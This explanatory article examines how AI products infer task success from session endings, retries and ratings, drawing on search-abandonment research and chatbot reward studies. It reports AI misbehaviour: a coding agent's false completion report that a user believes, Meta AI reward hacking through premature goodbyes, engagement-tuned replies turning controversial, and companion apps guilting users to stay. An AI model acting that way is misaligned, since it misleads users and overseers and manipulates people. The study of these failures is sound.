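# Session endings, retries and abandonment as signs of whether an AI agent succeeded

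## What a session log records and why its ending is ambiguous

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as editing files, running commands, searching the web or changing a customer's booking. Companies that run agents want to know how many tasks succeed. They seldom find out directly, because the product usually doesn't record the proof, such as whether the code still works a week later or the refund reaches the customer. So they infer the outcome from the session, which is one continuous stretch of exchanges between a user and the system, as divided up in the product's log. They derive an outcome label (success, failure or a score) from events such as the user leaving, asking again or pressing a button for another answer.

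An invented example shows why a session's ending can be ambiguous. A developer who runs an online shop asks a coding agent to fix a bug that charges some customers sales tax twice. The agent reads the checkout code, changes one function, runs the tests and reports in a completion message that the bug is fixed and all tests pass. The developer closes the window without replying.

Any of three things could have happened to produce this record. In the first, the change fixed the bug and the developer moved on to other work. In the second, she read the change, saw that it didn't fix the bug for orders with a discount code, and decided to write the fix herself. In the third, the change also fails for those orders, but she doesn't check it. The tests do pass, because none of them covers discounted orders, and she ships the code because she believes the report.

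The log can hold the same rows in all three cases. When a session ends, Copilot CLI, GitHub's coding agent for the terminal, produces an event with an identifier, a time, the working folder and one of five reasons: complete, error, abort, timeout or user exit. The event has no field for whether the agent solved the task. Claude Code, a similar agent from Anthropic, can export more detailed events to a customer's monitoring system, including every prompt, reply and tool call (one action, such as running a command). Each tool call has a success flag, which covers only that action. By default the export leaves out the text of prompts and replies.

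Rows that look like user decisions can have other causes. Claude Code logs a prompt event even on turns that the program starts by itself. It records an action as accepted when a settings rule allowed it without asking the user, and only a separate "source" field shows this. Before version 2.1.216, it also recorded some technical failures of the permission prompt as rejections by the user.

### The silent ending

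A silent ending is a session that stops with no further message from the user, whatever the reason. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), a study of ChatGPT conversations, describes two kinds of failure that can end this way. In a "walkaway", the user leaves without complaint before their goal is met. In a "confidence trap", the AI presents something false with unwarranted certainty and the user accepts it. Potts and Sudhof consider the walkaway the hardest pattern to identify because its only sign is the absence of another message.

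*Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) models the first two histories with a formula. At each turn, the user has some probability *s* of having found enough and some probability *p* of still having patience. The user continues only with patience left and the need unmet, so the chance of an ending is 1 − *p*(1 − *s*). That chance is one half for a user with endless patience (*p* = 1) who is as likely as not to have found enough (*s* = 0.5). It is also one half for a user who has found nothing (*s* = 0) and is as likely as not to have run out of patience (*p* = 0.5). An analyst who counts endings cannot tell these users apart, and the model needs further inputs, such as satisfaction with each turn, to do so. The formula also has no term for the third history, in which a developer believes a false report. She feels satisfied, which raises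 *s*.

Some users give up in ways that leave little trace in the log. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 users of chat assistants for *Feedback by Design*. Some restart the conversation or try a different model. One drops a task within 15 to 20 minutes if it isn't working, and another takes a mediocre answer and fixes it by hand because that is faster than more prompting. A participant who is short of time copies and pastes the output without thinking further about it, which is how the third history begins. In a survey of software developers, *Emotional Strain and Frustration in LLM Interactions in Software Engineering* (2025), 13 of 62 respondents lost motivation when the model failed them. They described trying for a while, then switching to other methods or stopping altogether. Most of the other respondents carried on with the task anyway, so a finished task is weak evidence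 that the agent completed it.

A user can give up without ending the session. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) counts abandoning the topic among users' passive responses to friction, and a user who abandons one topic can go straight to another.

Because the log contains so little information, designers have to choose how to interpret a session's ending. *TRACE* (2026) describes a system that searches the records of agent conversations for dissatisfied users. The system treats a thumbs-down, a failed tool call, and a user abruptly ending the session as high-confidence signals. Weaker signals, such as a rephrased question, must reach a combined score of 0.7 before the system escalates the session to a search for the root cause, but an abrupt exit doesn't have to meet that threshold. The system could therefore count a developer as dissatisfied when she closes the window because her bug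 is gone. Other products count silence as success.

The word "abandonment" has more than one definition. *A scalable framework for learning from implicit user feedback* (2020) defines it as leaving a conversation without completing it, so an analyst has to find out whether the user got what they came for before applying the term. In several products, it means any exit without a click or a reply, which is easy to count but doesn't take the user's need into account.

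### Follow-up messages and retries

Suppose the developer does write again: "It should cover discounted orders as well." This looks like a re-prompt, a new message that repeats, rephrases or corrects an earlier request. She may have asked for all orders at the start, and the agent missed some. She may have wanted only full-price orders and then changed her mind. Or she may have checked that the fix works and moved on to discounts, as she had planned.

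A user's wording often doesn't show whether they were satisfied. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), which trains models on users' own conversations, has a category for users who try again without saying what was wrong. One of its examples is a user who asked for 20 summer-camp themes, then for 20 more creative ones, then simply for 20 more. The user could have sent that last message because the second list was disappointing, or just as well because it was good and they wanted a longer one.

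More context makes a session easier to interpret. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding-agent sessions, uses each session's full transcript to distinguish "expert nitpickers", who correct the agent's output while their goal stays fixed, from "mind changers", who redirect the goal partway through.

Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) point out in *Reading Between the Lines* that a follow-up gives the next instruction and often shows what the user thought of the last answer. They used the tone of each follow-up to grade the preceding reply in a coding assistant inside Google. Their classifier kept marking pasted error messages as negative, so they added a step that removes the error log and classifies only what the developer wrote.

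Message counts are also ambiguous. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) treats continued conversation as a rough sign of user satisfaction, but in the Google logs, conversations with a negative tone lasted about ten turns and positive ones about six. The two need not conflict, since people may chat with a bot for the sake of chatting, while a developer with a bug wants the conversation to end.

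When users retry, they ask the system to produce a response again, usually by clicking a button. They may have found the answer bad, or they may be curious about another version. Dissatisfaction is the more likely reason for the tax bug, but curiosity is quite plausible for a logo or a wedding speech. The click includes no text whose tone could be analysed. Nam and colleagues mention that researchers could compare high regeneration rates with users' expressed sentiment, but they did not do this themselves. Claude Code also logs its own repeated attempts when a request to the model fails, so the analyst must separate these from users' retries.

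### Ratings and behaviour

The obvious way to resolve the ambiguity is to ask the user. Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives deliberately, typically a thumbs up or down or a score. Implicit feedback is what a company infers from behaviour, such as leaving, asking again or keeping the result. Sources draw the line between the two differently. Sharma and colleagues count corrections as explicit, the 2020 framework lists a follow-up that starts with "no" as implicit, and *TRACE* counts an abrupt exit as explicit.

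Companies rely on behaviour mainly because so few people rate anything. Nam and colleagues sampled 372 Google developers over nine weeks in 2025, covering about 36,000 turns. The assistant had thumb buttons beside every reply, but the developers used them on only about 200 turns, or 0.6 percent. The researchers attributed this to a lack of motivation to interrupt one's work. The tone of follow-up messages gave a positive or negative signal on about 8 percent of turns, but there were no follow-ups in the roughly one third of conversations where the developer sent one prompt and left. Some of the less experienced users whom Sharma and colleagues interviewed did not know that they could give feedback.

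Ratings also tend to arrive without the transcript that could explain them. Claude Code sometimes shows the question "How is Claude doing this session?", and according to Anthropic's *Data usage* page, the answer records only the rating. The transcript is sent only if the user agrees to a separate request. A company can therefore learn that a session went badly without being able to see why.

More ratings would help to separate the developer who got her fix from the one who gave up. They would do little to identify the one who believed a false report, because she would give a thumbs up. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that, under their own measure, a user can be happy with a plausible answer that is subtly wrong, or annoyed by a correct one. Detecting a false report that the user believed takes evidence that doesn't depend on her opinion, such as a test that covers discounted orders, or later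 evidence.

### Two kinds of error and the observation window

An outcome label can be a false success, which marks an unsolved task as solved, or a false failure, which marks a solved task as failed. If a company counts every silent ending as a success, it mislabels the sessions of the developer who gave up and the one who believed the report. If it counts them all as failures, it mislabels the session of the developer whose bug is gone. Treating every follow-up as a complaint also produces false failures whenever a good answer leads to the next step.

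The label also depends on the observation window, which is the time after a response during which the user's behaviour counts towards the label. Suppose the developer closes the session at 5 p.m. and returns at 9 a.m. the next day because customers are still paying tax twice. The label is success if the window ends when the session does, but failure if the window lasts 24 hours and the company can connect the two sessions.

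When a session counts as over is a matter of convention. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) closes a search session after 30 minutes of inactivity. Anthropic's *Monitoring* page distinguishes Claude Code sessions that start fresh from ones that users resume or continue, so an apparent ending may only be a pause.

Longer windows catch more late complaints, but they also delay every decision that depends on the label and let in more unrelated causes. Nam and colleagues looked at developers over a four-week period, then checked whether they used the assistant at all in the next four weeks. A more positive tone in the first period correlated only weakly (0.15) with returning, and people keep or drop a tool for many reasons.

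### From event to label to use

In most products, the program logs events and groups them into sessions. A rule, a trained classifier or a language model that reads the transcript then assigns each session a label for whether the agent succeeded. The company can use the same label for several purposes, and a wrong label does more harm in some than in others.

Dashboards are the lowest-stakes use of session logs, because a manager misled by a wrong figure can still ask people or look at individual sessions. Anthropic offers one that matches Claude Code sessions with commits (saved code changes) and pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase), then shows how many merged pull requests the agent helped with. Young (2026) observes in *Adoption Telemetry* that a usage dashboard cannot distinguish an employee who samples an AI assistant twice a week from one whose work the assistant has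 restructured, since both are active users.

In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares the results. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a difference in outcomes beyond chance comes from the version. The company then ships one version to everyone, so an inaccurate success label can lead it to ship the worse one. Hwang and colleagues report a search experiment in which click measures improved under a new ranking model, while a broader success label, which also counts users who find their answer without clicking, showed no significant gain. In another, a click measure fell although more users seemed to be getting their answer on the results page. The team investigated both results further before deciding.

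Some labelling error is tolerable in such a test. Let *q* be the share of tasks that a version solves, *f* the share of unsolved tasks labelled as successes, and *g* the share of solved tasks labelled as failures. The measured success rate is *q*(1 − *g*) + (1 − *q*)*f*. If *f* and *g* are the same for both versions, the measured difference equals the true difference multiplied by 1 − *f* − *g*. With *f* at 0.3 and *g* at 0.1, a true gain of ten percentage points appears as six. The smaller difference is harder to detect, but the better version still has the higher measured rate.

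That reasoning fails when the new version changes the error rates. A redesigned page can alter scrolling and reading time whether or not it serves users better. Hwang and colleagues do not use their label when a change affects the availability of the data it needs. A coding agent could change *f* by writing completion messages that users are less inclined to question.

A vendor that charges for each customer service conversation marked as resolved also gets paid for those marked wrongly, and the client has to discover the mistake before it can dispute the charge.

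A wrong label does the most damage in training, because there it changes the agent's behaviour as well as misleading the company about it. The label becomes a reward, the number that training pushes a model to increase. If a silent ending earns full reward, the model gets the same reward whether the developer got a working fix or believed a false report of one, and a convincing completion message can be easier to produce than a fix.

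## Web search: users who left because they had their answer

Search engineers had to interpret sessions that ended without feedback long before AI agents existed. Search logs record queries and clicks, and engineers took a click as a sign that a result was worth opening. They used clicks to train ranking systems and compare versions of an engine, and they counted a query with no click against the engine. Search researchers call a query with no click an abandoned query, whatever the user's reason for leaving.

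The rule made sense when a results page was only a list of links. By 2009, the leading engines also showed the weather, share prices, phone numbers and exchange rates on the page. Someone who typed "1 USD in GBP" and read the rate had no reason to click, so the rule wrongly counted such searches as failures.

### What a results page could have answered

Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, introduced the term "good abandonment" for searches where the results page itself meets the user's information need, so the user doesn't have to click a result or refine the query.

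Three researchers at Google sampled abandoned queries from one week of the company's logs in autumn 2008 to find out how often users left because they had their answer. They took 400 queries from phones and 400 from PCs in each of the United States and Japan, and 1,000 from phones and 1,000 from PCs in China. They counted a query as abandoned only if the user neither clicked nor searched again within 24 hours.

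The researchers couldn't tell from the logs what users had wanted or whether they got it, so they used their own judgement. First, they looked at the query alone and judged whether an ideal results page could answer it. They decided that one could answer "taxi fare nyc from la guardia" but not "free ringtones", because the user presumably wants the download itself. They marked ambiguous queries as "maybe". Then, for the queries that passed, they checked whether Google's actual results included the answer, which they didn't for the taxi fare query.

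In the US, 54.8 percent of abandoned mobile queries and 31.8 percent of abandoned PC queries could, or might, have been answered on the results page itself. Li and colleagues (2009) present these figures as an upper bound on good abandonment. The shares were lower in China (49.8 and 23.3 percent) and Japan (32.3 and 19.0 percent). Averaged over the three countries, Google's page clearly or possibly met the need for 70 percent of these mobile queries and 56 percent of these PC queries. *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search* (Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2016) cites the 2009 study for lower US figures, with 36 percent of abandoned mobile queries and 14.3 percent of abandoned desktop queries "likely good".

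All of these numbers are based on judgements about which searches a results page could have satisfied, not on reports from users. Such judgements can be wrong. Li and colleagues describe how one of them, while watching a basketball game, searched on his phone for IUPUI, the name of one of the teams. He saw on the results page which university it was and put the phone away. The researchers would have classified his query as a search for the university's website, which a results page can't satisfy. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a user can overlook an answer on the page. Li and colleagues recommended a large diary study with real searchers.

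Past failures may also change which searches appear in a log. Searches for local businesses were the largest class of potentially good abandonments on Chinese PCs but made up less than 3 percent of them on Chinese phones. Google often answered these searches poorly in China, and the researchers suspected that phone users had stopped trying them.

### Asking searchers why they left

For *Leaving So Soon?* (Diriye, White and colleagues, 2012), Microsoft researchers asked people why they had abandoned searches, using both a survey about past searches and questions at the moment of leaving. According to Abualsaud's University of Waterloo dissertation on abandoned searches, a browser plug-in showed participants a short questionnaire right after they abandoned a query. The participants included 186 people from Microsoft's campus, who are not typical searchers but knew why they had left.

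One in five abandonments had nothing to do with satisfaction. In Abualsaud's fuller breakdown, 41 percent of abandonments came from dissatisfaction with the results, 31 percent from satisfaction and 27 percent from neither. Users in the last group had thought of a better query before looking at the results (13 percent of all abandonments), decided the search wasn't important enough (3 percent), been interrupted, for example by a network failure (1 percent), or gave some other reason (10 percent). The 27 percent is higher than one in five, perhaps because of how the researchers treated the "other" answers, without which the share is 17 percent.

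The 31 percent isn't directly comparable with the 2009 estimates. In the Microsoft data, a query counts as abandoned even if the user goes on to type a better one. Li and colleagues excluded any query that the user followed with another within a day, so their sample probably contains a higher share of satisfied users.

When a session ends silently because the user's network failed, the ending is not evidence about the results. An analyst who sorts silent endings into only successes and failures has to mislabel this one, and either label adds noise.

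### Predicting satisfaction without clicks

A search engine can't survey every user who leaves, so researchers looked for signs of satisfaction in what people do on the page. Williams and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, did this for searches on phones in 2016. They collected two sets of training labels.

For one set, 60 participants carried out five small tasks, such as converting a measurement or finding a recent sports score, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Ratings of 4 and 5 counted as satisfied. Participants rated whole tasks, which often took several queries, so the researchers labelled only the last query of a satisfying task as satisfied and all the others as dissatisfied. The set had 461 abandoned queries, 148 of them labelled satisfied.

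The other set was larger but less direct, because it relied on crowd workers' estimates of whether users had been satisfied. The workers looked at abandoned queries from a digital assistant's logs, each with a screenshot of the results and the queries before and after it. Even with this context, the first two workers to judge a query agreed only 73 percent of the time.

One of the features estimated how long the user spent reading an answer box, based on how much of the phone's screen the box filled and for how long. That share changes as the user scrolls, so the calculation multiplies each share by the number of seconds it lasted and adds the results. If the box fills half the screen for ten seconds and then a quarter of it for four, its estimated reading time is 10 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.25 = 6 seconds. Other features measured swiping, the visibility of ordinary results, and the session, including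 whether the user rephrased the query.

Total time on the results page had no significant correlation with satisfaction in either dataset. Reading time per pixel of an answer correlated weakly with satisfaction (about 0.1), and more swiping correlated with dissatisfaction. Rephrasing the query had the strongest correlation with satisfaction in the participants' data, at −0.35, but the correlation was only −0.15 in the crowd workers' data. Part of the stronger correlation comes from the labelling rule, which automatically marked participants as dissatisfied with any query they followed with another.

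| Method | Accuracy, participants' labels | Accuracy, crowd workers' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Label every abandoned query a failure | 68% | 55% |
| Label it a success unless the user rephrased | 61% | 53% |
| Model using query and session features | 73% | 64% |
| Model that adds screen and gesture features | 75% | 68% |

The rule in the second row is similar to counting silence as success, as some customer-service products do. It identified most of the satisfied users, but more than half of the queries it labelled as successes had not satisfied the user. The full model did better than either simple rule. On the participants' data it beat the old practice of calling every query a failure by only seven points, but that practice never identifies a satisfied user.

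Williams and colleagues deliberately left out features that the search engine controls, such as whether the page shows a weather box. Including them would have made the model slightly more accurate, at 78 and 70 percent. But if a weather box raises predicted satisfaction, a ranking system tuned on that prediction can learn to show weather boxes even when users don't want the weather.

Mouse movements on desktop computers gave a similarly modest result. *Query Abandonment Prediction with Recurrent Neural Models of Mouse Cursor Movements* (Brückner, Arapakis and Leiva, 2021) used 107 abandoned searches in which the user had said whether an information panel was useful. The best model scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Users spent about the same time on the page in good and bad abandonments.

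### How the success metric changed

Researchers soon built predictions of this kind into the metrics used to choose which version of a search engine to release. In *Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics*, Khabsa, Crook and colleagues (2016) added a learned component to an existing success metric, so that a session with no click could count as a success based on the record of what was on screen. In an A/B test on traffic from millions of users, they found that including good abandonment significantly changed the metric's performance.

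Bing, Microsoft's search engine, went through several versions of the idea. In a talk called *No Interaction as Indicator of Search Satisfaction*, Machmouchi describes the earliest, which treated certain elements on the page as a sign of success. The next version combined offline and online methods, and the one after that used the user's behaviour across the whole session. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Machmouchi, Awadallah and colleagues (2017) argue that success or failure is too narrow a description of a search and propose measuring its utility to the user.

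Microsoft's recent Session Success Rate still depends on human judges, who watch video recordings of complete searches and label them. A model then learns to reproduce their labels from logged behaviour. Hwang and colleagues report that judges considered 53.2 percent of abandoned queries successful and 6.5 percent of clicked ones unsuccessful. The sample deliberately over-represents difficult sessions, so these rates don't describe Bing as a whole. The model treats an abandoned query as a success when the user engaged with the page, didn't scroll down immediately or scan far, and didn't rephrase the query in a way that suggested difficulty.

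On abandoned queries, the model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures) is 0.68. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the rule the model replaced scored 0.45. After about seventeen years of work on good abandonment, a specialised model with detailed screen data still mislabels roughly a third of these queries.

Hwang and colleagues also compared the new metric with how often users return, which is itself only a proxy for success. They used twelve A/B tests in which how often users returned had clearly changed. The two measures moved in the same direction in seven tests and in opposite directions in one. In the other four, the new metric showed no significant change. Agreement was best for changes to ranking and presentation.

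AI-written answers on results pages have made the question more pressing because they remove many clicks. *Explaining zero-click search* (Rijo, 2026) reports that estimates of the share of Google searches that end without a click range from 22 to 68 percent. Fewer clicks need not mean more satisfied users. *No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026), an opinion piece critical of Google, describes a study by Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen in which Google's AI summaries reduced clicks but did not measurably improve users' ratings of search quality or ease of finding information. *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* (Southern, 2026) reports an experiment that found no measurable difference in time on site or returns to search between clicks with and without summaries. If the summaries had removed only clicks of little use, the remaining clicks should have looked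 better.

### Time spent on a clicked page

Clicks were an imperfect sign of satisfaction too, since people open pages that turn out to be useless. The usual correction was to measure dwell time, the time a user spends on a clicked page before the next recorded action. Under a popular rule, a click counted as a sign of satisfaction if its dwell time was at least 30 seconds.

*Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction* (Kim, Hassan and colleagues, 2014) describes two clicks that the rule misclassifies. One user spent 55 seconds on a page about abdominal aortic aneurysms but was dissatisfied, according to human judges. A medical page takes a while to read even when it doesn't help. Another user spent 19 seconds on a page about what to serve with chicken parm and was satisfied.

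The researchers took about 100,000 clicks to see how the right cut-off varies. They assumed that users who rephrased their query after a click were dissatisfied and the rest were satisfied, which they admit is crude. For each kind of page, they fitted one curve to the dwell times of satisfied clicks and another to those of dissatisfied clicks, then found the dwell time beyond which satisfaction was more likely. This cut-off was about 160 seconds for easy pages, 175 for moderate ones and more than 200 for difficult ones. On moderate pages, dissatisfied clicks were most common at around 30 seconds, which is where the old rule started counting clicks as successes. The data held equal numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied clicks, so the cut-offs would be lower in real traffic, where most clicks are satisfied.

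Kim and colleagues then tested their predictions against human judges' labels, again with equal numbers of each kind. A model that used only dwell time was right 57 percent of the time. One that used the topic, reading level and type of query, but not dwell time, was right 74 percent of the time. Combining these with dwell time interpreted for the kind of page raised accuracy to about 81 percent.

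### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

Much of this applies directly to agents. A developer may close her coding session because a meeting starts, just as a searcher may lose her connection. Ten minutes spent reading a proposed change could mean something different for a one-line fix than for a new payment system. The completion message, which the agent writes itself, is closely comparable to the weather box.

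But good abandonment requires that what the user reads is what she came for, and with agents it often isn't. The searcher who wants an exchange rate has it as soon as she reads it. The developer with the sales tax bug wanted working checkout code, but she sees a report that the code works. A judge watching a recording of the search can check whether the rate appeared, but a recording of the developer's session wouldn't show that the fix fails for discounted orders.

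Whether users can check an answer depends more on the task than on the product. A developer who asks an agent only which function calculates the tax can open the file and check, much like a searcher. A searcher who reads a wrong AI summary about a drug dose and leaves satisfied is more like a developer who believes an agent's incorrect report. Her reading time and lack of scrolling would look like those of a user who got the right answer.

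## Social chatbots: leaving and retrying counted as failure

People mostly use social chatbots for company or entertainment, so leaving doesn't suggest they found an answer, as it may when someone leaves a page of search results. Customer-service products often treat the end of a conversation as a sign that the problem is solved, but makers of social chatbots have tended to treat it as a sign of boredom. Two systems from 2023 used this interpretation to decide what a chatbot should say next. Their language models are obsolete, but the first system ran on an app with millions of daily users, and the researchers who built the second checked what kind of reply this interpretation favoured.

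### Chai's two labels

Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or figures from fiction. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company tried to make the characters' replies more engaging. Paying people to rank tens of thousands of replies would have been slow and expensive, so the researchers based their labels on users' behavior.

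The first label depends on whether the user keeps writing. A chatbot response is labeled 1 (good) if the user sends at least *K* more messages after it in the conversation, and 0 (bad) otherwise, where *K* is a number the researchers choose. With *K* = 1, a response is good if the user replies to it at all. With *K* = 2, the last two responses of every conversation count as bad. The researchers found that *K* = 2 worked better than *K* = 1 and that higher values didn't help further, but the preprint gives the size of the improvement only as the placeholder "X%".

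The second label is based on the retry button. A response gets 0 if the user regenerated it at least once, and 1 if not. Irvine and colleagues define the retry rate as the share of all responses that users regenerated at least once.

These rules can count a successful conversation as a failure. Suppose a student who can't sleep the night before a history exam talks to a chatbot that plays a mentor. After five turns she feels better, closes the app and falls asleep.

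| Response | What she thinks of it | User continues, *K* = 1 | User continues, *K* = 2 | No retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Asks what is worrying her | Helpful | good | good | good |
| 2. Gives advice about a driving test | Useless, so she types a correction | good (wrong) | good (wrong) | good (wrong) |
| 3. Offers a rhyme for remembering dates | Likes it and presses retry to get another | good | good | bad (wrong) |
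| 4. Suggests a breathing exercise | It calms her down | good | bad (wrong) | good |
| 5. Wishes her good night | A nice way to end | bad (wrong) | bad (wrong) | good |

Chai got its best retention from a label that required both continuation and no retry. With *K* = 2, that label correctly classifies only the first of these five responses. It counts the breathing exercise as a failure because the student needed only one more message after it, and the driving advice as a success because she continued the conversation to correct it.

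Two wrong labels at the end of a long conversation matter little, but many of Chai's conversations were short. Of the 531,044 that the company recorded on 25 October 2022, half had ten messages or fewer, counting both sides, so the student's conversation is about as long as the median. The app also ended some conversations because it limited users who didn't pay to 70 messages a day. The labelling rule makes no exception for these conversations.

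Such a crude rule can work if dull replies end conversations more often than good ones do, because a model that learns from millions of examples can pick up the difference even though many individual labels are wrong. This holds for accidental errors, such as when a user leaves because their bus has arrived, but not for replies that regularly come last for a good reason. Users often leave after "Good night", so more data only strengthens the model's prediction that it is a bad reply.

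### Choosing among several replies

Chai used the labels to train a reward model, which predicts how likely a response is to be labeled "good". The reward model was a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and in most tests its input was the last 256 tokens (word fragments) of the conversation. The chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, further trained on novels because ordinary dialogue data had made its replies bland.

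The researchers combined the two models through best-of-*N* selection. The chatbot writes *N* different replies to the same message, the reward model scores each one, and the app shows the user the reply with the highest score. Chai used *N* = 4. If the four scores are 0.62, 0.55, 0.81 and 0.40, the user sees the third reply. This method doesn't change the chatbot, so it can only favour replies that the chatbot would sometimes have written anyway.

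More candidates give the reward model more influence. Going from 4 to 16 lengthened conversations by a further 13.6 percent, but doubling the number of candidates, *N*, also doubles the computation, and slower replies shorten conversations. When the researchers delayed responses by one second, conversations became 3 percent shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6 percent shorter. Those users left earlier because of the wait, but the continuation label would count the chatbot's last message as a failure.

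### Longer conversations and returning users

Chai ran A/B tests in which some users got replies chosen by the reward model and others got the same chatbot without it. According to the paper's abstract, average conversation length rose by as much as 70 percent. But the largest increases in the experiments the paper describes were 51 percent for a reward model trained on 12 million examples and 54 percent for a reward model combined with a different version of the chatbot.

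A separate test followed new users for thirty days and compared three reward models, each trained on a different label. Retention here means the share of users who chatted on the thirtieth day after their first conversation. The figures are relative to using no reward model, so a 30 percent increase would mean that 13 in every hundred users returned instead of 10.

| Label used to train the reward model | Conversation length | Retry rate | Retention |
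|---|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The continuation label lengthened conversations the most but increased retention the least, by about half as much as the retry label. That difference is larger than the margins of error (about 4.5 points on each figure), so conversation length was a poor guide even to Chai's own commercial goal. The retry button may be the better signal because a user who presses it is reacting to a particular reply, whereas people leave for many reasons.

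These results provide little evidence about the quality of the replies. Higher retention is some evidence that people liked the chatbot more, since few people return to an app that bores them. But nobody compared the replies, and the tests can't show whether the mentor characters gave better advice or whether the people who came back were better off for it. Chai did ask users to rate 5 percent of responses from one to four stars, but the paper doesn't report whether the reward models improved those ratings. The average conversation length also leaves out every conversation of more than 100 messages, because a few very long ones (one in a thousand ran past 5,000) made the average unstable. The measure therefore excludes the heaviest users, for whom it matters most whether longer conversations were better.

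### What kind of reply keeps people writing

In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Richard Yuanzhe Pang and four colleagues at Meta and New York University studied the replies in public logs from BlenderBot, a Meta chatbot. The logs contain 3.1 million messages from each side, sent between August 2022 and January 2023. One of their labels, "replied", counts a response as good if the user sends another message and bad if the user leaves, which is the same as Chai's first rule with *K* = 1.

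They trained a classifier to predict this label, had BlenderBot write 20 candidate replies to each message, and kept the candidate with the highest score. This is again best-of-*N* selection, which they call sample-and-rerank. They also tried a stricter label, "joy & length", under which a response is good only if the user's next message has at least five words and another model detects joy in it. Leaving counts as failure under both labels, but an angry answer counts as success only under "replied".

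Five crowdworkers voted on each pair of replies, comparing the chosen one with BlenderBot's ordinary one. The language model GPT-3.5 then checked 200 replies from each system for various kinds of behaviour, a simpler task on which it agreed with the researchers more than 90 percent of the time.

| | Ordinary BlenderBot | "Replied" | "Joy & length" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes won minus votes lost | – | −1.0 points | +9.5 points |
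| Controversial | 17.0% | 24.5% | 8.5% |
| Unfriendly | 9.0% | 12.5% | 6.0% |
| Off-topic | 11.5% | 16.0% | 12.0% |
| Asks for information | 32.5% | 47.5% | 49.0% |

Choosing replies that people were likely to answer did not produce replies that people preferred. The "replied" system won 32 comparisons, lost 33 and tied 35. It also produced the most controversial replies of any system tested. Pang and colleagues suggest that controversial replies may provoke users into answering one more time, and that unfriendly ones may antagonise them into responding.

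This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it, and some of the differences are small. The increase in unfriendly replies is 7 out of 200, which could easily be chance. The difference between the two labels is much less likely to be chance, with 49 controversial replies under "replied" and 17 under "joy & length". Less controversy is not always an improvement, however, because, as the researchers point out, a chatbot that avoids it may also avoid serious conversations about injustice or a user's bad day.

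They had hoped to test a label closer to Chai's *K* = 2, based on how many more messages the user would send. They dropped that label because their classifier predicted it with at most 59 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Chai measured what users did but not what the replies were like, so there is no direct evidence that its longer conversations came from provocation. Pang and colleagues never showed the replies they examined to live users, so there is also no direct evidence that BlenderBot's more controversial replies would have kept people talking.

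### A label that favoured goodbyes

Another team at Meta trained a model on the heart reactions that users can leave on replies from the Meta AI chatbot (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart. The team chose hearts because users who gave them more often were more likely to still be active in their second week.

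People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Training used hearts as a reward, which changed how the chatbot behaved. In an A/B test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28 percent more of them. It also used "bye" in 2.8 percent of its replies, up from 0.72 percent, and asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one example, a user says hello and the chatbot replies that it was nice chatting. In another, a user types gibberish several times and gets a warm farewell each time. The model's helpfulness score fell by 16 percent. Han and colleagues call the goodbyes reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what it was meant to measure. A version with a third of the weight on hearts avoided the repeated farewells, but its use of "bye" still rose to 2 percent.

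Leaving is the same event in all three systems, but the labels scored the reply before it differently. The continuation labels counted that reply as a failure, and BlenderBot's chosen replies became more provocative. The heart label often counted it as a success, because hearts tended to come at the end of a conversation, and Meta AI began to say goodbye too early. The researchers did not set out to encourage either habit.

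### When users say goodbye

Later research looked at what companion apps do when a user says they are leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) begins by measuring how often users say so. In three sets of chat logs, between 11.5 and 23.2 percent of conversations contained a farewell, so most ended without one. Farewells were more common in longer conversations.

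The researchers then tested six popular apps. In 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user for four exchanges and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and two people classified the app's response. Across the five commercial companions, 37.4 percent of the responses used guilt, teasing or some other emotional pressure to make the user stay. The share was 59 percent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai and 13.5 for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never used such pressure.

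In interviews, users describe similar behaviour over months of use. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, spoke to 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chats. Their companions kept asking follow-up questions even when the conversation had reached a natural end. One participant found that arguments with her companion used up her free messages, so she had to pay to make up with him. Another companion threatened suicide when the user wanted to break up. App interfaces can also discourage leaving. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, found that closing a chat in the HiWaifu app brings up a suggestion to talk to similar characters.

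None of these studies had data on how the companies trained their models, so they can't establish that a label like Chai's caused the behaviour. Chai, which published the continuation label, had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells among the commercial apps. The companion that threatened suicide was playing a book character with a mental illness, so the threat may have come from the role.

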